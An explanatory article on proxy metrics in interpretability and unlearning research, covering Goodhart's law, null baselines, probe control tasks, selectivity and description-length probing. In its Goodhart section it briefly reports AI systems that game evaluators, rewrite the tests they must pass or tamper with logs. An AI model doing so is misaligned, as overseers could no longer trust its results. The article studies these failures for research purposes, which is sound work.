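# Proxy metrics that made interpretability and unlearning methods look better than they were

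## What a proxy metric is and how it can mislead

Researchers who study what a neural network represents, or who try to remove knowledge from one, can rarely measure success directly, so they measure something easier, a proxy metric, and take it as a sign of success. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested one such metric, a model's accuracy on questions about the facts it was meant to forget. Several unlearning methods lowered a language model's accuracy on facts such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. Deeb and Roger then briefly retrained the model on some of these facts, and its accuracy on the others returned to at least 88% of the original model's, even though nobody could guess those from the facts used in retraining.

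The low accuracy before retraining was a proxy metric, which is a quantity that researchers measure or optimise in place of the property they care about. That property is the target, in this case the absence of the facts from the model. A null baseline is a system that lacks the target property by construction. Researchers score it with the same metric to learn what score to expect when the property is absent. For their null baseline, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen them. The model answered at most 31.2% of the four-option questions correctly, where blind guessing would give 25%, so a score of 31% on that test is not evidence of knowledge.

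Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or personality directly either, and they use the term "construct validity" for the quality that makes a proxy good. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure. The paper reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and found that 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

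### Inside a language model

A language model takes text split into short pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this using its weights, a large set of numbers set during training. The weights are arranged in layers, and for each token, each layer produces a vector that is often thousands of numbers long. These vectors, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

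Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, expresses the stream after any layer as the sum of the input token's vector and everything the layers so far have added. Some of the additions come from attention, which carries information between positions in the text, and the rest come from small networks that transform the vector at one position.

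Much of the research in this field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In a toy case with three numbers, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) might stand for "this text is about France". We measure how strongly an activation points that way by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives 11 for the activation (5, 10, 2) and −0.2 for (1, −1, 7). The first text would then be about France and the second would not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form of the assumption, that some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all of them are. The weak form has considerable experimental support. For instance, researchers have found a direction that makes a model more likely to refuse a request when they add it to the residual stream and less likely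 when they remove it. Even for refusal, Barez and colleagues warn that the direction may be only one of several structures through which the model represents the concept.

Models also seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. The usual explanation, summarised in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), is superposition, in which the network stores concepts along directions that are not at right angles to one another. As a result, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot identify concepts just by examining neurons one at a time.

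Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. For language models this is normally the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.9 for the right token gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of texts. Because a network can memorise the examples it trains on, researchers test it on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. In the experiment on forgotten facts, Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 questions and held out 157.

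Most of what follows concerns four measurements. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations, and researchers treat its accuracy as evidence that the network represents the property. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds activations from a few active units out of a large set. Researchers treat a small error with few active units as evidence that it has found the concepts the model uses. An explanation score measures how well a text description predicts where a neuron or unit is active, and researchers use it to judge whether the description is correct. Unlearning changes a trained model to remove specific knowledge, and researchers treat low accuracy on questions about that knowledge as evidence that it is gone.

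In each pair, the target is a stronger claim than the metric. Barez and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations closely without computing them the way the model does, in which case a low error is weak evidence about the model's computation. They add that a unit with a clear human meaning may not affect what the model does next.

### Four ways for a proxy and its target to part

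In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when people start using it to control something. This is now called Goodhart's law, a name people use for several different effects. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four types. It considers a goal G, which nobody can observe, and a metric M, which someone uses in its place by accepting only the options for which M exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the selection stronger.

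Regressional Goodhart can arise from measurement error alone. Suppose a score M equals true quality G plus random noise. Choosing the highest scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If quality and noise both follow a normal distribution around zero with the same spread, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is still unlikely to be the best player.

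With normal noise, picking the candidate with the top score is still sensible. The score exaggerates its quality, but a higher score still goes with higher expected quality. Rare, very large errors can make the top score no better a guide than chance. Imagine 1,000 candidates with a true quality between 0 and 10, and an instrument that is almost exact except that it wrongly adds 100 points to two of them. Those two will rank first and second, but their quality will be that of candidates drawn at random. Selection can even do worse than random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, the correlation between metric and goal turns negative among the top scores.

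In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between M and G held only in the range where somebody checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for, so its readings no longer match the damage. The same thing happens when a simple formula approximates a more complicated relationship. Suppose the true benefit of a dose x is x − 0.01x². Between 0 and 10 the benefit nearly equals the dose, so anyone with data only from that range would conclude that more is better. But the benefit peaks at a dose of 50 and is back to zero at 100. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional case to interpolation and the extremal case to extrapolation, and describes the extremal case as harder to foresee because the change can be sharp.

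Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric by means that don't advance the goal. For example, a teacher who alters recorded marks raises the class average without teaching students anything. In a subtler version, the metric and the goal share a common cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that score other models' answers, gives a possible example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a scoring model could learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its score would then yield longer answers that are no better.

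Unlearning research seems to provide a real example. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forget the names of invented authors, and found that training had suppressed the stock phrase that opened each answer ("The full name of the author is") more than the name that followed it. A model that can no longer produce the opening phrase will fail the test even if it retains the name. When they fine-tuned the model on name questions about different authors, the forgotten names came back.

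Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. In the standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant say may be legend, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it, leaving more snakes than before. The 2022 study of scoring models set this variant aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their evaluator on purpose. That reason applies less to newer systems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that exploit the biases of the model judging them, rewrite the tests they are meant to pass, or tamper with logs.

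The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use and that its regressional case does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection seems fair, since every imperfect measure has some error and a category that covers them all does not distinguish much. For judging a particular metric, it is more useful to ask how strongly it can be optimized before it fails.

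### Proxies that fail with and without optimisation

Some proxies are only noisy, meaning that their scores scatter around the right value and more measurement narrows the scatter. Deeb and Roger calculate that, with 157 held-out questions and two runs, chance alone could move an accuracy by up to about 5.5 percentage points in either direction, which is small compared with the recoveries they report. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

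A proxy can also mislead because a trivial system satisfies it, and repeating the measurement then only gives a more precise wrong number. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this problem in τ-bench, which tests AI systems as customer-service agents. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the correct outcome is that nothing happens. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, had passed 35%. The problem is much smaller in the benchmark's retail section, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that doing nothing satisfies 5 of 115 tasks. Null baselines are useful because they measure how much of a score an empty agent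 can get. The airline score was a poor guide from the day of its release, before anybody had optimised for it.

Other proxies work well until somebody optimises them. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors, once left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a program could read them and pass. Ordinary programs would have no reason to look there, so the flaw would hardly affect their scores, but a search that keeps whatever passes could find and exploit it. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in language model training. Early on, a high score from the evaluator goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then drives the model towards outputs of a kind that was rare in the evaluator's training, where superficial features decide the score. The paper defines the proxy gap as an output's true value minus its measured value. The problem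 begins when training moves towards outputs whose measured value is high while their true value is falling.

A null baseline will not reveal this kind of failure, since the empty system does not search for flaws in the metric. Researchers need a second measurement that was not used in the optimisation, though it too can only approximate true quality. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, notes that true quality cannot be computed in practice, and that the evaluator is the part of an automated research system most exposed to gaming because the system optimises it directly. The danger presumably grows with the number of candidates the system tries.

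### A failed metric and a useless method

When a metric turns out to be weak, the claims that rested on it lose their support, but the method may still work. The empty agent's 38% shows that the airline score could not be used to distinguish an agent with some skill from one with none. The GPT-4o agent may still have had some skill, because its 35% may include bookings that the empty agent, which does nothing, could not have made.

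In Deeb and Roger's results, the recovery of at least 88% concerned facts that the model had learned in its original training. They had also added invented birthdays by fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, retraining brought back less than 35% of the original accuracy on these birthdays, close to what a model that had never seen them could reach. After the third method, RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on the material to be forgotten, retraining again recovered most of the knowledge. They suspect that fine-tuned facts are less deeply embedded and easier to remove, and they tried only one such set, so this is weak support for using the methods on anything that matters. But it does limit the finding that "the knowledge was only hidden" to particular methods and particular facts.

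A method that fails a better test can sometimes be fixed. Before unlearning, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions about their invented authors in many ways, so that the training could not concentrate on a single stock phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, the same fine-tuning on other authors' names no longer restored the forgotten names.

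## Probe accuracy before and after control tasks

To train a probe for parts of speech, researchers start with sentences in which linguists have tagged every word as a noun, a verb and so on. They run a network over the sentences, save the activation for each word, and train the probe to predict the tag from the activation alone. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The probe's score is its accuracy on held-out sentences.

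*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) described the simplest kind of probe, the linear probe. It takes an activation h and computes Wh + b, which gives one number per class. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, and training adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy loss. Each row of W is a direction in activation space, so the probe measures how strongly h points along one direction per class. A multilayer probe, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), puts one or more layers of hidden units between the activation and the output, so it can combine features in ways that a linear probe cannot.

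Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. A probe on the raw input chose the wrong category 99% of the time, and a probe near the end of the network did so 31% of the time. Later layers made the information in the photograph easier for a linear classifier to use, but they could not add to it, because each layer computes its activations from the layer before. They compared their probes to thermometers, which is fair only if the probe adds little of its own. They warned that a probe with too many inputs might fit even random labels, which would make its accuracy meaningless.

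### What researchers concluded from high accuracy

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, turned each sentence into a single vector. They trained probes to predict the sentence's length, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first. Their stated premise was that if no classifier can predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode that property in a useful way. They did not state the converse, that the vector usefully encodes any property a classifier can predict from it.

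Adi and colleagues showed that a probe can succeed with little help from the sentence vector. Averaging the word vectors of a sentence discards word order, yet a probe on such averages could tell which of two words came first 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When they removed the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two words, accuracy fell by about 3 points. The probe had mostly learned which English words tend to come before which others. Accuracy fell much more when they repeated the test with vectors from an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word while updating a running memory, so those vectors did carry information about word order.

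Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) wrote in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* that if a classifier can predict the tense of a sentence's main verb, then the network stores readable information about tense. They built ten such tasks and ensured that no target verb form appeared in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe could not succeed by memorising those verbs.

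An LSTM with random weights, running on pretrained word vectors, reached 89.2% accuracy on the main verb's tense. The same network trained to translate English into French reached 89.5%, and an average of the word vectors reached 89.1%. Much of this accuracy comes from redundancy within sentences, since the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in 95.2% of the test sentences. Training helped more with whether the subject was singular or plural, raising accuracy from 85.8% to 90.3%. Conneau and colleagues took the untrained network's scores as a sign that its architecture suits sentences. Another possibility is that the probes learned much of each task themselves, since they had a hidden layer and 100,000 training sentences per task.

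In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) extended probing to a wide range of syntactic and semantic tasks. They tested four models, including ELMo (a two-layer LSTM language model) and BERT (an early transformer). They scored the probes by F1, which penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. Two-layer probes on ELMo scored 96.7 for part-of-speech tags and 93.9 for the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on.

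Tenney and colleagues compared these totals with the scores of probes on ELMo's word vectors alone, before the network had taken any context into account. Those probes already scored 90.4 and 80.4. The researchers credited the network only with the difference, and concluded that the models encode syntax more than meaning. They also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones, and found that the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the improvement.

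### The missing premise

The inference from a high probe score to a claim about the network runs roughly as follows.

1. The network is frozen, so training the probe adds nothing to the activations.
2. The probe receives the activations and nothing else.
3. The probe predicts the right tag for nearly every word in sentences outside its training set.
4. The probe did not learn the tagging task itself.
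5. Therefore the network represents parts of speech.

Readers can check the first three premises from the set-up and the results. The fourth usually went unstated, though the conclusion depends on it. An activation for the word "walk" normally contains enough information to identify the word, so a probe can learn from word identity alone that "walk" is usually a verb. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't prevent this, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

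Memorising the tag each word had most often in the training data is enough to label 89.9% of words correctly in a standard collection of newspaper sentences. A stronger probe could also memorise combinations of neighbouring words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that, in the extreme case where the activations preserve the input completely, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. High accuracy would then show only that the network had preserved its input.

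### Networks that had learned nothing

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) measured how well a probe does when the network has learned nothing. Their baseline was an LSTM left at its random starting weights, which they compared with LSTMs trained to predict the next word, translate, predict the following sentence, or reproduce their input.

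Their probes had 1,000 hidden units and predicted the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, using about 50,000 annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They trained the probes on 100%, 10% and 1% of the training sentences. The table compares tagging accuracy for the first layer of one untrained network with that for the best language model.

| Probe training data | Most frequent tag for each word | Untrained network | Best language model |
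|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 89.9% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

With all the data, training the network seems to add only 3.3 points of accuracy. With 1% of the data, it adds about 20, and the untrained network falls below the most-frequent-tag rule. The gap between the trained and untrained networks also grew, from about 8 points to more than 20, on a harder set of 1,327 labels describing how each word combines with its neighbours.

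The amount of probe data changed which networks looked better. With all the data, the untrained network beat every network that Zhang and Bowman had trained to reproduce its input, the best of which reached 93.1%. That result alone could suggest that this kind of training was worse than none. But with 1% of the data, the first layer of the best such network scored 82.3%, compared with 74.5% for the untrained network.

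Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data was memorising configurations of neighbouring words along with their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from an activation, choosing among about 1,000 words. The untrained networks did better than any trained network. Memorising neighbouring words therefore cannot explain why the trained networks gave better tags, since those words were harder to read from the trained networks' activations.

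The comparison with an untrained network supports the claim that the trained networks had learned some syntax. It does not measure how much of the 97% accuracy reflects syntax, because memorising words may be easier or harder from an untrained network's activations than from a trained one's.

### How a control task works

For their control task, Hewitt and Liang kept the trained network and changed the labels. For each word type (an entry in the vocabulary), they drew one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones, as in the real data. They then gave that tag to every token (occurrence) of the word in the corpus. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, every "dog" is labeled an adverb in both the training and held-out sentences.

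In symbols, if C(v) is the random label for word type v, the correct output for a sentence x₁, …, x_T is C(x₁), …, C(x_T). A probe of the same design then trains on the same activations with these labels. The network cannot have learned the labels, since they did not exist when it was trained, so the probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

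selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their other task was to find, for each word, the word it depends on in the sentence's grammatical structure. The answer is a position, and the available positions vary with the length of the sentence. For the control task, they therefore randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: the answer is always the word itself, always the first word in the sentence, or always the last word.

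A control task needs random labels, but it also needs structure, meaning that each word keeps the same label everywhere. If the labels were not random, they might match something the network represents, and the control score would no longer isolate the probe's contribution. Without this structure, a probe could memorise the training examples and still have nothing to use on held-out ones. Even a very powerful probe would score at chance, and its selectivity would just be its accuracy on the real task minus a constant.

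Several papers have used this weaker kind of control. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed models for whether two countries share a border, and shuffled the answers as a control. Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way task and got an average accuracy of 33.2% over 13 models, against 69% to 91% with the real labels. Shuffling can expose some errors, such as test answers leaking into the probe's inputs, but it does very little to show whether a probe recognised individual words and recalled their labels.

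Probes can also exploit structure that doesn't involve words, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate activations associated with success from those associated with failure. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could have predicted success from position alone. One control gave every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, which kept the position's success rate but broke the link to particular questions. The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Subtracting the shuffled control's score left an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so the probes used information beyond position.

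### Equal accuracy, different selectivity

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on 39,832 Penn Treebank sentences and worked mainly with the first of ELMo's two LSTM layers. Two of their probes tagged 97.2% of held-out words correctly, or 972 in every 1,000. One was linear, and the other had a hidden layer of only 10 units. On the control task, the linear probe got 712 of every 1,000 words right and the other got 806:

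- linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- probe with 10 hidden units: 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6

Both probes use the same activations and reach the same accuracy, but the linear probe is less able to memorize arbitrary labels, so its 97.2% is better evidence of what ELMo encodes.

The control result of 71.2% measures how much the probe can memorise when there is nothing else to learn. The probe may rely on memory much less when the labels are real, so selectivity does not split a score into a memorised part and a genuine part. Selectivity can also be negative. A lookup table would tag only about 90% of real words correctly, because many words take different tags in different sentences. In the control task each word has only one label, so the table would be right for every word that appeared in training and would probably score higher than on the real tags.

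The table gives the part-of-speech results for all the main probes. The default multilayer probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and the restricted ones had 10. The restricted linear probe could use only 10 independent directions in the activations.

| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
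| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Two hidden layers, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, restricted | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Accuracy on real tags varies by only half a point across the table, while selectivity ranges from 3.4 to 33.0. The default probe with one hidden layer could learn meaningless labels for most of the vocabulary, well enough to get 92.8% of held-out words right. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence by itself of what ELMo represents.

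Dropout was then the most popular way to keep probes simple. It switches off a random share of the inputs and hidden units during training, here 40%, so that the probe does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Dropout slightly lowered the selectivity of both multilayer probes, which makes sense because it aims to close the gap between training and test accuracy, and a memorised label for "dog" works just as well on test sentences.

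Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity far more, and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part-of-speech tags, in line with Zhang and Bowman's results. The right amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised it too. Stopping training early made little difference.

The results on the grammatical-structure task were less clear-cut. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. The bilinear probe, a counterpart of the linear probe that compares two activations at a time, scored 89.0% and 82.4%, for a selectivity of 6.6. On this task, dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7 and its accuracy to 90.4%. The setting that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for the same probe reached a selectivity of only 7.9.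 The case against dropout therefore applies mostly to multilayer probes.

The multilayer probes remained the most accurate on this task even after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity. They concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. A researcher who always chose the most selective probe might miss this information.

Hewitt and Liang also looked at the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten multilayer ones. The multilayer probes were better at telling nouns from adjectives, but they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that these probes found signs of "plural" and signs of "proper noun" separately and combined them into a category that ELMo may not use for the word. They did not test this hypothesis further.

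### A different choice of layer

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first LSTM layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2%, compared with 96.6% on the second), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first).

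The reversal comes entirely from the control task, where accuracy falls from 71.2% on the first layer to 65.2% on the second. The first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can probably recognise individual words more easily there, which may explain its 0.6-point lead on real tags. That lead is therefore poor evidence that the first layer represents parts of speech better, though these results don't establish that the second does either.

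Hewitt and Liang also ran ELMo's basic word vectors through an LSTM with random weights and trained the same probes on the result. With one hidden layer, the probe reached 97.1% accuracy on the random network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 1.6 on the random network and 8.8 on ELMo's second layer. The probe on ELMo therefore had less opportunity to rely on word identity and must have used something else in the activations. Accuracy alone would have suggested that ELMo's second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

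On the grammatical-structure task, Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer than on the second (6.7 against 6.2) and also more accurate (89.7% against 84.5%). This is an exception to their claim that the second layer is consistently more selective across all probes. Which layer does better therefore depends on the task and the probe as well as the metric.

### Selectivity in later work

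Researchers still use selectivity to report probe results, although some have criticised it. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a part-of-speech control task for six languages and applied it to seven language models. Selectivity was positive at every layer for five of the languages, but not for Igbo, which comes from a language family that is scarce in the models' training data. Raw accuracies were quite high overall, so reporting only accuracy would have made the results look better. Aduah and Meyer used untrained networks as the baseline for classifying news articles by topic, because giving each word a random label makes no sense when the task is to label a whole text.

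Low selectivity also needs careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues treat it as a sign that one cannot tell what the probe has used, not that the property is absent. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports results for linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B with German text. Selectivity for a word's inflection, such as its tense or number, rose from 0.286 at the first layer to 0.597 at the last. Selectivity for its lexeme, the dictionary word behind the inflected form, never exceeded 0.113. This is probably because a lexeme depends almost entirely on which word it is, so predicting it requires much the same word-by-word memorization as the control task. Subtracting control-task accuracy would then remove most of the score whether or not the model represents lexemes.

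*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) adapted control tasks to properties of more than one word. It followed 12 linguistic properties through 19 stages of training in two language models. Some of the properties were statistics about how often two or three tokens occur together. For these, the control task gave each pair or triple its own random label, because labelling single words would not have tested whether a probe had memorised the combinations.

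## What probe accuracy can and cannot show about a model

Researchers have used probe accuracy to support three different claims about a property such as part of speech: that a network's activations contain information about it, that the information is easy to read out, and that the network uses it to produce its output. Each claim needs its own evidence. Much of the dispute over selectivity comes from people having different claims in mind.

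### Whether the information is present

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, gave the first claim an exact meaning. Let T be a word's tag and R its activation. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before anyone sees the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information:

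I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss, measured in bits, is always at least as large. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should use the strongest probe they can train, and it makes no sense to ask whether the network encodes the task or the probe has learned it. Pimentel and colleagues add that the best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table, so preferring selective probes means preferring probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

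Under the same framework, a network's activations cannot hold more information about the tags than the sentence does, because the network computes them from the sentence. They also cannot hold less if no two words in context ever get exactly the same activation, which is almost certainly true, because the activations then determine the sentence. The same reasoning applies to an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct. Nearly every network therefore holds this information, so its presence does not show what training achieved. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language, not about the network.

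Real probes can miss information that a model's activations contain. "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and to 0.39 with fastText. BERT's activations also reveal which word it is reading, so in theory it can never do worse than fastText. But fastText did slightly better in six of the languages, because the probes had too little data to extract everything.

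The best reply to the advice to use the strongest probe is that, with finite data, any probe measures what it can extract, not what is there. Pimentel and colleagues concede that researchers who prefer simple probes may be interested in ease of extraction, and they call for a precise definition of it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) later offered one, a version of mutual information that depends on how much data the probe has.

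### How easily a probe can read it

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses another measure of how easily labels can be extracted from activations. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits she must send for Bob to know every label. If both already had a trained probe, a label to which it gave probability p would take −log₂ p bits to send, which is the cross-entropy loss in bits. But Bob has no probe, so the description length must also account for giving him one.

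One method, the variational code, adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The other, the online code, never sends the weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂ and so on, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the total is

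t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁, given their activations)

A probe that learns the rule from few examples gives a short code. Description length, which is the length of that code, therefore accounts for probe size and the amount of training data, both of which earlier researchers had restricted by hand.

Voita and Titov applied minimum description length probing to Hewitt and Liang's tagging data and control task, using the default probe with two hidden layers. The table gives accuracy in percent and variational code length in kilobits.

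| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Code, real tags | Code, control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

On the word vectors, the probe predicted random labels more accurately than real ones, but the real labels had a shorter description length. Across the 10 probe designs tested, accuracy was higher for random labels in 8, while description length was never shorter for them. The variational method also removes units that the probe does not need. It left 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer for real labels and 137 to 481 for random ones.

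Description length does not show why a property is easy to read from a representation. The real tags have a shorter code on the first LSTM layer than on the second, although selectivity was higher on the second. But the random labels also have a shorter code on the first layer, so some of its advantage may come from words being easier to recognise there. The trained network did not always have the shorter code. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was 54.3 kilobits for a randomly initialised network and 56.8 for ELMo's second layer, though the online code reversed the order.

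In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) probed GPT-2 without a separate classifier. They trained a prefix of 200 vectors that, when placed before the sentence, makes GPT-2 output the tag while its weights stay fixed. The table compares the percentage accuracy of this method with that of ordinary probes.

| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, control | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, control |
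|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On an untrained network, the prefix did barely better than always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself. Yet its selectivity on the trained network, 19.8, was the lowest of the three. Li and colleagues question the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can account for accuracy on random labels. They argue that if this were true, accuracy on those labels would not fall so far when the network is untrained.

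A defender of control tasks can answer that GPT-2 did not contain the random labels, so the prefix must have learned them with the trained network's help. The 74.48% accuracy on those labels then shows that the method can teach GPT-2 an arbitrary labelling, and its 94.28% on real tags may also reflect some teaching, though it need not have memorised the real tags. Selectivity is best read as a property of a probe and a set of activations together, not of the probe alone.

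### Whether the model uses it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Others were trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses. Probes for tense scored 82.8% on one of the past-tense networks and 82.9% on its mixed-tense counterpart. Guessing would score 50%.

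The networks had largely kept this information from the pretrained word vectors they started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, with the same design and the full training data, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The experiment shows that a network can encode tense without needing it, but doesn't test whether tense affected the network's answers.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it and observing what changed. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe did about as well as always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any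 deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

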